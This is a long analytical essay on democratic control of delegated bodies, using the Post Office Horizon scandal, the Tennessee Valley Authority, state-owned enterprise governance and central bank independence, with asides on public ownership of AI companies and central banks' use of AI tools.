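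A veto that has never been used may also be useless. The best evidence that it works is a history of proposals that managers changed or withdrew after talking to the minister. Without that history, we have to ask whether the minister could use the veto. Pettit says that officials do not act voluntarily when the alternative would be very bad for them, and the same standard fits a veto. A minister whose veto would stop next week's pension payments has very little choice. So a public that wanted something else would have got a different outcome only if the minister would have known what to block and could have accepted the consequences of blocking it.

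The last example is an owner who can dismiss the managers but could not run the organisation without them. Aghion and Tirole's managers had real authority because they knew more than the owner, but these managers would have power even over an owner who knew everything. If replacing them would cost £2 billion, the owner would lose money by dismissing them unless their departures from its wishes cost it more than that. It might dismiss them at a loss to warn their successors, but the successors would know that it could not afford to do so often.

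Such an owner still has some control. It can dismiss any one manager, as a hospital can dismiss any one surgeon, and it will get its way on matters the managers care little about, but it will lose where they care and act together. The public's wishes therefore affect the outcome only within the range the managers will tolerate, and that range is wider when the managers are easier to replace. Automation could widen it by giving the owner a substitute for a difficult management team. But if only one supplier's machine can do the job, the owner still depends on an agent it cannot replace.

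### Control and insulation

A body that the government can easily override is also one that a ruling party can easily capture. In practice, ministers hold the power of override, so a body that does well on the override test can do badly on equal say. For example, a party that can dismiss a public broadcaster's managers at will can use the broadcaster against its opponents at the next election, which makes it harder for voters to remove the party.

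Legislatures therefore insulate some bodies with long fixed terms, limited grounds for dismissal or a requirement for more than a simple majority. These measures protect bad managers as well as good ones. In a 100-seat parliament where a simple majority can dismiss a board, a party with 51 seats can replace it with loyal supporters. If dismissal takes two-thirds, that party needs votes from other members, but 34 members can now keep an incompetent board in place. The former central banker Paul Tucker has proposed principles for deciding when such insulation is legitimate.

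Bovens explains that assessments of the same body often differ because people expect different things from accountability. From a democratic point of view, it should let elected representatives change what officials do, while from a constitutional one it should prevent anyone, including elected leaders, from abusing power. Judicial review of legislation can look good from the constitutional point of view and improper from the democratic one, because judges limit what an elected majority may do. Bovens adds that accountability should also help officials learn from their mistakes, and warns that very strict democratic control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies".

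Pettit's theory reduces this conflict but does not remove it. He wants control to be exercised by several authorities that check one another and by citizens who can vote, sue, publish and protest, rather than by a minister giving orders. On this view, insulating a body from the government can be compatible with popular control if courts and auditors can still examine it and the public can still change its purpose by some slower route.

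How long it can safely take to amend a body's legal purpose depends on the body's work. A two-year process may suit an institution whose mistakes build up gradually, but it suits an AI company much less well, because the company might train and release several generations of models before the amendment took effect.

### Good results or continuing control

Some political theorists don't think a public needs this much control, because they hold that a government's power is justified by what it achieves for people, or by the quality of those who govern. Pettit discusses Daniel Bell's *The China Model*, which defends rule by officials chosen for their ability and virtue. A more moderate view is that voters should be able to remove a government with poor results in periodic elections, but should leave the experts alone in between.

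A good practical argument for the moderate position is that people have limited attention. Most people can judge whether prices are rising or their children's school is any good, but few could judge the technical choices behind either. The IEET essay suggests that people who had to vote on everything would come to see voting as a chore and inform themselves less. Pettit himself thinks periodic elections to representative assemblies are the only feasible system, so the disagreement is about what else citizens need between elections.

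He thinks they need the means to contest decisions, and a state that has to respond when they do. Elections alone give voters only rough control over a delegated body. One vote has to cover thousands of decisions, voters often judge a body by figures the body itself produced, and a new government may inherit managers it cannot replace. Elections work best where voters can see results before the next vote and mistakes can be reversed.

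Pettit's comparison with slavery is less convincing for some public bodies than for others, because his argument concerns the state's power over people who cannot get away from it. Viewers can switch off a public broadcaster, and someone who dislikes a publicly owned chatbot can use a private one. For services like these, good results and regular elections may be nearly enough. The case for continuing control is much stronger where people cannot avoid the body and its mistakes take years to show. Both would be true of an AI system that a government used throughout its administration, and by the time the mistakes appeared, the officials who could have done the work themselves might have left.

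## State-owned companies: the British Post Office and the Tennessee Valley Authority

A state-owned enterprise is a company in which the state holds a controlling stake. Governments have owned railways, banks and power companies for more than a century, which gives us a long record of how well states control the managers they hire. Two of these companies went wrong in opposite ways. The British state left its Post Office largely alone for two decades while the company prosecuted innocent people. The US president cannot legally give orders to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, but he has repeatedly dismissed its directors, and the company has changed course to suit him.

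### The Post Office and Horizon

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office. From 1999 the company installed Horizon in its branches, a system supplied by the Japanese firm Fujitsu that recorded each sale and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, and followed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. When a branch held less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference and often suspected theft.

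Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, because English law allows private prosecutions, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and ran the prosecution. The Department for Work and Pensions also took about 100 sub-postmasters to court over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

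The law of evidence made these cases easier for prosecutors in England to win. They once had to show that a computer had been working properly if they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in branches. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

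The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the defendant now had to find signs of a computer fault first. Those signs were in error logs that Fujitsu kept and the Post Office could request. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. Fujitsu's expert witness defended the system, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

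Software can be right nearly all the time and still cause most of the apparent thefts. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and Horizon shows a false shortfall in one balance out of every thousand. That produces 144 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts caused another 50, software errors would still account for about three shortfalls in four. These numbers are invented, but they show why Horizon's overall reliability was weak evidence against any particular sub-postmaster. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

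### What ministers heard

The state owned every share in the Post Office throughout, at first through Royal Mail and from 2012 directly. Ministers delegated the shareholder's work to a unit of officials called the Shareholder Executive, which became part of UK Government Investments in 2016. From 2012 one of its officials sat on the company's board. Delegation therefore ran from voters to Parliament, a minister, the shareholder officials, the board, the executives and finally Fujitsu, and information about Horizon had to travel back up the same chain.

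In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned the company that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and had not told the courts. This put past convictions in doubt. Clarke's advice became public only in 2020, during the appeals.

**From the executives to the board.** MPs had pressed the Post Office into hiring Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm described two defects that had affected 76 branches, and added that it had so far found no system-wide problems. Executives stressed the second finding. In 2014 the government's nominee director sat on a board committee that discussed cutting back the role of Second Sight, the one source of information that the company did not control. The Post Office ended the firm's contract the next year.

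Jo Swinson, the minister responsible in 2013, told the House of Commons that the investigators had found no system-wide problems. Her officials had relied on the company's account. She told the public inquiry in 2024 that the Post Office had misled her and that officials had not challenged it enough. A later minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked for a fresh look, and the company's new chair, Tim Parker, commissioned a review from the barrister Jonathan Swift. In 2016 Swift recommended further investigation of Horizon and of past prosecutions. On legal advice, Parker did not show the review to his board, and the minister received only a summary.

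**From the minister to Parliament and the public.** In May 2010 the minister Ed Davey at first refused to meet Alan Bates, the former sub-postmaster who led the campaign for justice. Davey wrote that the government kept at arm's length from the company and that Horizon was an operational matter. MPs who wrote on behalf of constituents met the same obstacle, because the officials who drafted the replies got their facts from the Post Office.

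McCubbins and Schwartz would have expected "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from those affected, to work here, since the people the Post Office harmed complained for years. It failed because officials passed each complaint to the Post Office itself. Ministers also had a respectable reason for not looking further, since the policy of keeping politicians out of day-to-day business was meant to protect the company from political interference.

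### The judgments and the inquiry

Bates and 554 other sub-postmasters challenged the company's account in court. In March 2019 the High Court ruled that the Post Office owed them a duty of good faith and could not assume that a shortfall was their fault. The company responded by asking the judge, Peter Fraser, to stand down for bias. Ministers could have replaced the board, but they let it decide whether to make this request. The application failed, and in December 2019 Fraser found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts from elsewhere without the sub-postmaster knowing.

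The company had settled the claim a few days earlier for £57.75 million. Most of the money went to legal costs and the claimants' financial backers, leaving about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 per claimant.

The government launched a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, and gave it full legal powers in 2021. He published the first volume of his report, on compensation and the effects on people's lives, in July 2025. He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also made an early finding, quoted by The Post Office Project, a group of legal academics, that senior and less senior employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Williams criticised both the Post Office and the government for being needlessly adversarial towards people claiming compensation.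 In its reply, *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office said that more than £1.2 billion had been paid so far to 9,100 people.

The inquiry's first volume does not cover the subject most relevant to public ownership, the role of government departments as the Post Office's shareholder, although Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists it among the inquiry's subjects. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) described the rest of the report as highly unlikely before September, because the inquiry was still notifying people of criticisms it might make of them. The police, whose investigation cost up to £750,000 a month, were waiting for the final report before recommending any charges.

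In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about Bates's campaign, which finally made the state act as the Post Office's owner. Within two weeks the prime minister had promised to overturn the convictions by law, and Parliament did so in May. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) also connects the government's moves on compensation that January with public anger after the drama. The state had always had the power to replace the Post Office's leaders, and the High Court had set out most of the facts in the drama four years earlier, but ignoring them had now become politically damaging.

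The state could replace the Post Office's leaders far more easily than it could replace Horizon. An attempt to build a successor ran late and over budget, so the company was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the second judgment.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the grass roots

Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, control floods and bring electricity to a poor region of the American South. It now sells power to about 10 million people in seven states, takes in nearly $14 billion a year and receives no taxpayer money. The president nominates its nine directors and the Senate confirms them.

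The TVA's early leaders described it as a new kind of democracy that would work with local people and institutions instead of taking orders from Washington. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the authority in the early 1940s and reported in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that it had handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The groups became part of the authority's decision-making. In return for their support, the TVA sided with them against federal agencies trying to help poorer farmers and retreated from a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

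Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership to protect itself from threats. In informal co-optation, powerful groups get a real share in decisions without anybody announcing it. In formal co-optation, ordinary people get committees, meetings and some of the responsibility, but little power. The TVA used both. The colleges and the farm lobby shaped policy, while the voluntary associations of farmers mostly helped to carry it out.

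Later scholars have disagreed more about the causes than the outcome. Atif Ansar, in a paper introduced by Legal History Blog's *Ansar on a Neglected Classic* (2017), reads the book as an account of ideals that gave way under outside political pressure. *Power Plays*, a historical study of the authority's early decades, puts more weight on open conflict within the New Deal. On either account, inviting "the public" to take part favoured people who were already organised, so Bawn's objection to oversight by complaint applies to participation too.

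### An owner who intervenes

By law, the president cannot direct the TVA's policies, but he can dismiss its directors (Chattanooga Times Free Press, *Under fire from Trump, TVA agrees to keep IT workers*, 2020). In 2020 the TVA was replacing about 200 of its computer staff with contractors, some of whom employed foreign workers on temporary visas. The workers' union had protested for months with little success. A campaign group then spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements aimed at President Trump, who saw one. On a Monday in August he dismissed the chair and another director and threatened to dismiss more until the TVA dropped the plan. By Thursday the new chair had met the White House chief of staff and the TVA had reversed the decision.

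This case passes the override test most clearly, because a member of the public with a grievance got the president to act, and the state-owned company reversed its decision in three days. It is also slightly alarming, because nobody had to show that the outsourcing was a bad decision. The complaint succeeded because it reached the president through his television.

During his second term Trump used the same power more broadly. He dismissed one director in March 2025 and the chair on 1 April, which left the board with four members, one short of a quorum. Maize notes in *Trump tosses TVA into turmoil* that the White House gave no reason. Trump dismissed a third director in June. The authority could keep running its existing programmes but could not approve major new ones for more than nine months, until four of his nominees took their seats on 12 January 2026.

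Until then, the remaining directors could still refuse the president. *Officials react to TVA CEO departure* (Dassow, 2026) reports that a White House official pressed them in July 2025 to demand the resignation of the chief executive, Don Moul, and that they declined. A day later, however, the authority abandoned a gas plant that a country singer allied with the president had opposed.

In February 2026 the new board voted unanimously to keep open two large coal plants that the authority had planned to close, and it removed renewable energy from its strategic plan, according to WUOT's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). At the same meeting it agreed to supply electricity to a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. TVA (2026) described the coal decision as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy". Steve Cohen, a Tennessee congressman,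 had asked the board to wait because the authority had given the public no notice and no chance to comment. Moul announced his retirement in April.

The president got less than he asked for on pay at the Tennessee Valley Authority. In March 2026 he signed a memorandum telling the board to cap everyone's total pay at $500,000, including that of the chief executive, whose target was $6 million. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices* (2026) includes the condition that the cap be consistent with the authority's annual survey of pay elsewhere. Energy Central reported that by the end of May the authority had cut 15 executive posts and frozen executive pay, but still planned to follow market rates. Although the president had largely chosen the board, it kept some discretion where the law gave it a reason to.

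Replacing directors has taken much longer than dismissing them. Two directors are still serving after their terms ended and must leave on 3 January 2027, which would reduce the board to four members again, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). The president nominated four people on 3 December, but the Senate has not yet confirmed them.

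The table applies the five tests of control to both companies.

| Test | Post Office, 1999 to 2024 | TVA, 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Ministers set the subsidy and the size of the branch network but did not question the prosecutions | Energy policy followed the president's wishes within weeks of the new board taking over |
| Information | Ministers relied mainly on the company, and the company ended its outside investigators' contract | Board votes are public, but critics objected that the coal decision came without public notice |
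| Override | Full legal power, hardly used | No power to give orders, but frequent use of dismissal |
| Replacement | Leaders replaceable, Fujitsu much less so | Executives replaceable, directors only as fast as the Senate allows |
| Equal say | Sub-postmasters and their MPs had little effect until a television drama | Customers have no vote on the board, while the president and the state's senators have great influence |

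Whether the TVA passes the direction test depends on which public counts. Trump won a national election with a well-known energy policy, and he won Tennessee by a wide margin, so a supporter can fairly say that the chain of delegation worked. But the people who pay the bills and breathe the air live in seven states, and most of the voters who elected him live elsewhere. *Years in the making, TVA’s long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes, 2026), written for a regional environmental group, argues that politics and industry shaped the authority's 2026 plan more than household customers did. *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reports that four of the president's board nominees gave money to Republican politicians, including a Tennessee senator who supported them, while the Senate was considering their nominations.

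### What good practice recommends

Governments have tried to write down a middle way between these two owners. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, first published non-binding guidelines on governing state-owned companies in 2005 and revised them in 2015 and 2024. The 2024 *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* advise a government to explain why it owns a company, set clear objectives, choose directors on merit, and then leave operations to the board and managers. They also call for independent external audits and for the state to separate its roles as owner and regulator. This separation is directly relevant to proposals for the state to own shares in AI companies whose models it also judges.

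The guidelines recommend that the owner be informed and active. The British state followed much of their other advice with the Post Office. It had a specialist ownership unit, an independent chair, a board with commercial experience, and a settled policy of not interfering. But it lacked information from outside the company, so its hands-off policy meant trusting whatever the executives reported.

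The OECD also recommends that a single body own state companies, or at least coordinate their ownership, instead of leaving each company to its industry's ministry. Singapore did this in 1974 with Temasek, a state holding company, and China did it in 2003 with a commission that now also sets AI targets for the firms it oversees. Staff who oversee dozens of companies learn how boards work, and an energy ministry that does not own the power company will find it easier to regulate it fairly. But a central body adds another layer of delegation, and its staff tend to know finance better than the industry itself. The Post Office's overseers came from this kind of specialist unit and knew a lot about balance sheets, but the danger lay in the accounting software and the court cases.

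Norway is the usual example of state ownership done well. The policy analyst Matt Bruenig, who defends state stakes in AI companies, has long cited it. Apart from its oil fund, the Norwegian state holds direct stakes in about 70 companies, including 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor and a majority of the telecoms company Telenor. One ministry manages most of the commercial holdings and publishes a yearly report stating the state's goal for each company. Ministers and civil servants do not sit on the boards. The state acts by voting at shareholders' meetings, and the national audit office checks how ministers use that power.

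Norway's government was a hands-off owner, but it still acted when something went wrong. In 2015, during a corruption scandal at VimpelCom, a foreign company in which Telenor held a large stake, the industry minister Monica Mæland concluded that Telenor's chair, Svein Aaser, had not told her everything he should have. She announced that she no longer had confidence in him, and he left. She enforced a rule that the company must keep its owner informed, without trying to run Telenor herself. Nobody enforced that rule at the Post Office.

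Norway's success is hard to reproduce by copying its rules alone. Norway also has strong courts, a free press and little corruption. In a country without these, ministers might use friendships with board members to influence decisions, even under the same rules.

### How often politicians interfere

Much of the best evidence on political interference comes from banks, because researchers can compare state and private banks' loans to similar customers. Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, used records of loans to more than 90,000 firms in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002. Firms with a director who had stood for election borrowed 45 per cent more than others and had default rates 50 per cent higher. Only government banks gave them this preferential treatment.

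The pattern extends beyond Pakistan. *Politicians and Banks* (Dinç, 2005) compared government and private banks across many countries in the 1990s and found that government banks increased their lending in election years relative to private ones, by about 11 per cent of a government bank's loans. *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending* (Sapienza, 2004) found that state banks in Italy charged similar firms lower interest than private banks did, and that the discount was larger where the party affiliated with the bank was stronger. These are routine effects spread over thousands of loans, and detecting them doesn't depend on a scandal coming to light.

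Other studies measure what happens when the people in charge gain independence. *Autonomy and Incentives in Chinese State Enterprises* (Groves, Hong and colleagues, 1994) followed nearly 800 state firms through the reforms of the 1980s. Managers who gained the right to decide what to produce tied workers' pay more closely to results, and productivity rose. The firms that gained this right first may already have been better run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

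Bandiera, Best and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). The experiment involved 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group more freedom from the auditors who had to approve each purchase. Those officials paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality, and the savings were largest where the auditors had been slow to approve purchases. The buyers worked for government offices rather than a state company, but the problem of an overseer who must approve every decision is the same.

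More checking can also help. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, he arranged for the government to raise the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their real cost and compared it with what the villages claimed to have spent. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points.

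Olken's result and the Punjab result can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of control. In Punjab, overseers had to approve purchases in advance, and removing some of that control saved money. In Indonesia, auditors checked the work afterwards, using evidence the builders had not supplied. A state can do a lot of this kind of auditing while requiring very few advance approvals.

### Too little control or too much

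Political interference by state owners looks more common than passive ownership, at least in lending, though nobody has counted how often each occurs. Interference in lending happens every election year in many countries, and politicians have obvious reasons to do it. Five of the six studies above point to harm from too much control, and one points to benefits from more. Earlier editions of the OECD guidelines treated passive ownership and political interference as equally serious.

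The count is biased toward interference, though, because researchers can detect it in data on prices and loans, while they can't measure neglect until a court or a journalist uncovers the harm. A 2010 study of British state companies would probably have listed the Post Office as a well-governed firm whose ministers respected its independence.

Both faults can occur in the same company. In the early 2010s Brazil's government held down the fuel prices charged by Petrobras, the oil company it controls, to contain inflation. Over the same years contractors were bribing the company's managers and politicians to get overpriced contracts, and in 2015 Petrobras wrote off about $2 billion for the cost of that corruption. The government tightly controlled the price of petrol, which voters see, but knew very little about what was in the contracts.

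## Central banks: independence, models and removal from office

When Brazil's government held down Petrobras's fuel prices, it pleased voters immediately but deferred the cost. Governments face the same temptation with interest rates, on a larger scale. Cheaper loans soon help borrowers and employers, while any inflation they cause usually comes a year or two later. Most rich democracies have therefore given control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers cannot direct.

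Who owns a central bank has little to do with who controls it. The British state has owned the Bank of England since 1946, but control of interest rates passed from the chancellor (the finance minister) to the Bank in 1997. In the US, commercial banks own the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, but the president and the Senate choose the board of governors that supervises the Reserve Banks.

### Why an elected government would give up the decision

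The standard argument for central bank independence starts from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can get worse results than one that cannot change its mind. This is true even if everybody agrees on the goal and the government understands the economy perfectly.

In their example, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. One reason is that firms and workers fix wages in advance, so when prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The formula is u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π), where u is unemployment, u* its normal rate, π inflation, πᵉ expected inflation, and λ the strength of the effect.

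Suppose normal unemployment is 5 per cent and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. Suppose also that the public's dissatisfaction equals inflation squared plus 16 times the unemployment rate. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Unemployment | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
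| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |

The government promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the government does best by breaking the promise and delivering 4 per cent, which cuts dissatisfaction from 80 to 64. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent from the start. Keeping the promise would then push unemployment up to 7 per cent, so the government delivers 4 per cent. Unemployment ends where it began, but with 4 per cent inflation, dissatisfaction is 96. It would have been 80 if the government had been unable to break its promise.

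Kydland and Prescott's other example is a flood plain. A government may say it will never build flood defences there, but people know it will once enough houses stand on the land. So they build there unless a law stops them.

The override test for control of a public body therefore has an exception. A public can sometimes get more of what it wants by giving up the power to intervene, provided it can still change the arrangement slowly. Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years.

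They were arguing for fixed rules, though, not for independent central banks. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) pointed out that a fixed rule needs only a technical institute to apply it. *Central Bank Independence* (2020) adds that the argument supported using interest rates to control inflation over the medium term, which ministers could do themselves. Governments tried this in the 1970s and early 1980s, with mixed success. The argument for an independent bank owes more to the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who in 1985 proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and leaving that person free to respond to unexpected events.

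The evidence that independence works is reasonable but not overwhelming. Debelle and Fischer report that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no loss of growth. The relationship disappeared when researchers added poorer countries, and even among rich countries, public hatred of inflation may explain both the low inflation and the independent bank. They also found that countries with more independent banks lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s the US lost output of about 1.8 per cent of GDP for each percentage point fall in inflation, while Germany, whose central bank was famous for its independence, lost about 3.6 per cent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent.

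### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence decides what to aim for, for example whether stable prices matter more than steady output. A bank with instrument independence decides only how to reach a goal set by somebody else. Their model was New Zealand, where a contract with the government stated the central bank's goals precisely and left it to choose the method. They thought elected politicians should make the trade-off between inflation and recession, because the public has to live with the result.

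The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The chancellor sets its inflation target, currently 2 per cent, by letter at least once a year, and a committee of nine people sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must publish a letter to the chancellor explaining why. The Treasury may also give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, but these lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. No government has used this power.

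The Federal Reserve has more say over its own goal than the Bank of England does. Congress has told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", without saying what counts as stable or what to do when these conflict. The Fed set its own 2 per cent target in 2012. In 2020 it decided that after a period of low inflation it would aim somewhat above 2 per cent for a while, and in 2025 it dropped that policy. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. By the direction test, the British arrangement is clearly better, since a new government can change the target with a public letter. A chancellor could misuse that letter to excuse inflation before an election, but the public would see the change.

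### Tucker's principles

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to work out when this sort of independence is legitimate in *Unelected Power* (2018). He worries that unelected officials hold power that voters cannot easily take back, so he sets conditions that a task should meet before a legislature insulates it from day-to-day politics. Applying them to a publicly owned AI company gives a rather discouraging result.

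| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | A publicly owned AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes, an inflation target | Not yet, because safety, access, jobs and income compete |
| The public's preferences about the goal are settled | Mostly | No |
| Politicians would struggle to stick to the policy they prefer | Yes, for Kydland and Prescott's reason | Sometimes, for example when a delayed release would cost the state money |
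| Experts are confident that the tools work | Yes, with long delays | Much less so |
| The agency need not make big choices about values or who gets what | Disputed | It would make them constantly |

Tucker adds requirements for the agency's design. The statute should set out its purposes, powers and limits, and who makes its decisions and how. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion, and reveal enough for legislators to judge both its performance and the arrangement itself. Everyone should know in advance what happens if an emergency takes the agency to the limits of its powers.

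Critics object most often to the condition about distribution, since every change in interest rates helps either savers or borrowers. Tucker answers that many policies affect who gets what as a side effect, and that his rule concerns agencies that deliberately choose between groups. That distinction works fairly well for an ordinary rate rise, but less well for central banks' bond purchases after 2008, which were meant to push down long-term rates and also raised the price of assets that mostly richer people own. When rates later rose, the Bank of England lost money on its purchases, and the Treasury has paid it tens of billions of pounds to cover the losses.

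The political theorist Leah Downey argues in *Our Money* (2024) that legislatures gradually lose the ability to govern monetary policy when they delegate it and move on. Tucker relies on legislators to revisit the agency's purpose, but Congress has not changed the Fed's basic mandate since 1977. Congress could legally take back power over monetary policy, but fewer and fewer of its members would know how to use it.

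### Who answered for the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation reached 9.1 per cent in the US in June 2022 and 11.1 per cent in the UK that October, after years in which both countries' central banks had worried that it was too low. Both banks raised interest rates late and then very quickly. The Bank of England raised its rate from 0.1 per cent in December 2021 to 5.25 per cent in August 2023.

In Britain, the Bank of England had clearly missed its target, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write repeated letters of explanation and face repeated questioning by MPs. He kept his job because the legal grounds for dismissing a governor cover things like bankruptcy, long absence and unfitness for office, and a missed target would hardly be enough. In the US, the failure was harder to judge because the Fed had said in 2020 that it would accept inflation above 2 per cent, without saying by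 how much or for how long. On 12 May 2022, a day after official figures put inflation at 8.3 per cent, the Senate confirmed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, for another term by 80 votes to 19. Australia came closest to imposing a penalty. Its government ordered an outside review of the central bank and then declined to reappoint the governor, Philip Lowe, who had said that rates were unlikely to rise before 2024 but raised them in 2022.

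Keeping the governors was defensible. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, and the economist Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that most of the early rise in American inflation came from energy, food and shortages, which interest rates could not have prevented. A missed target is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, and an accurate forecast can be luck. Overseers who cannot judge a committee by its results have to judge its reasoning, which requires knowing how it reached its decisions.

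The central bankers explained themselves at length, but most of the consequences, which Bovens counts as part of accountability, fell on politicians. Voters removed the governing parties in Britain and the US in 2024, and high prices were among their main complaints. Those governments had influenced inflation through their spending, but the central bankers had set interest rates, and voters had no way to punish them.

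### A committee and its software

In 2023 the Bank of England's board of directors asked Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting, and he published his findings in April 2024. In May 2021 the Bank had predicted that inflation would be about 2 per cent two years later, but it was 8.7 per cent. Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly.

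He was more critical of the forecasting tools. Some of the important software was out of date and lacked functions that staff needed. The main economic model, COMPASS, in use since 2011, had serious weaknesses, and staff had patched it so often that it had become complicated and slow. This made it hard to explore what would happen if the committee's assumptions were wrong. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast.

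Formally, the forecast belongs to the committee. Its nine members, including four outsiders whom the chancellor appoints for their expertise, discuss it and can change it. But they depended on staff to tell them which questions the system could answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the members kept formal authority while some of the real authority lay with the staff and, through them, with the programmers who had made choices about the system years earlier. COMPASS was a set of economists' equations rather than AI.

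Other forecasters' similar errors matter as much as the bad software, because an outside opinion helps only if its source is not prone to the same mistakes. A committee that doubted its staff in 2021 could have asked another central bank or a City forecaster, but it would probably have received the same wrong answer.

Central banks have since moved quickly to use AI in this kind of preparatory work. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own jointly, reported to the G20 governments on the use of AI in gathering statistics, analysing the economy, overseeing payments and supervising banks. It presented AI as an aid to human judgement. The European Central Bank uses machine learning to cross-check its staff's inflation forecasts. Its bank supervisors have one tool that searches and analyses documents and another that reads questionnaires completed by people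 nominated to run banks.

The Reserve Bank of Australia and the European Central Bank both use AI but say that people make the decisions. Michele Bullock, the Reserve Bank's governor, said in September 2025 that it was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy, or any other policy. It was using AI to help with research and analysis, including a tool that searches notes from more than two decades of interviews with businesses. In the European Central Bank's supervisory work, officials still judge whether a nominee is fit to run a bank.

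This limit is sensible, but it is easier to enforce at the vote than in the months before it. If software selects which of 20,000 interviews a committee hears about, it has some influence over the rate even though it never recommends one. So far, the public has to rely mostly on the banks' own accounts of how large that influence is. A bank could measure it by preparing the material for some meetings twice, with and without the tool, and checking whether the two versions give members a different picture of the economy.

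If most central banks relied on the same two or three American models, shared mistakes like those of 2021 could become more common, because their staff would be using similar tools to read the same data. In January 2026 the Bank of Korea introduced an AI assistant, built with the Korean company Naver, that runs on the bank's own internal network. This protects confidential data and makes the bank less dependent on foreign companies, though it still depends on Naver.

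### Who may dismiss a commissioner

This independence would mean little if a president could dismiss officials because of how they voted. The British Parliament can protect central bank officials from dismissal with an ordinary Act and repeal that protection with another. In the US, the courts have had to decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to provide such protection.

President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and protects consumers, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this limit on the president's power in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, as *A President Unbound* notes. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive.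 Congress later used similar protections for dozens of commissions.

The Supreme Court reversed itself on 29 June 2026, when *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held by six votes to three that President Trump was entitled to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. He had told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The commission makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority considered this executive power, and held that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it.

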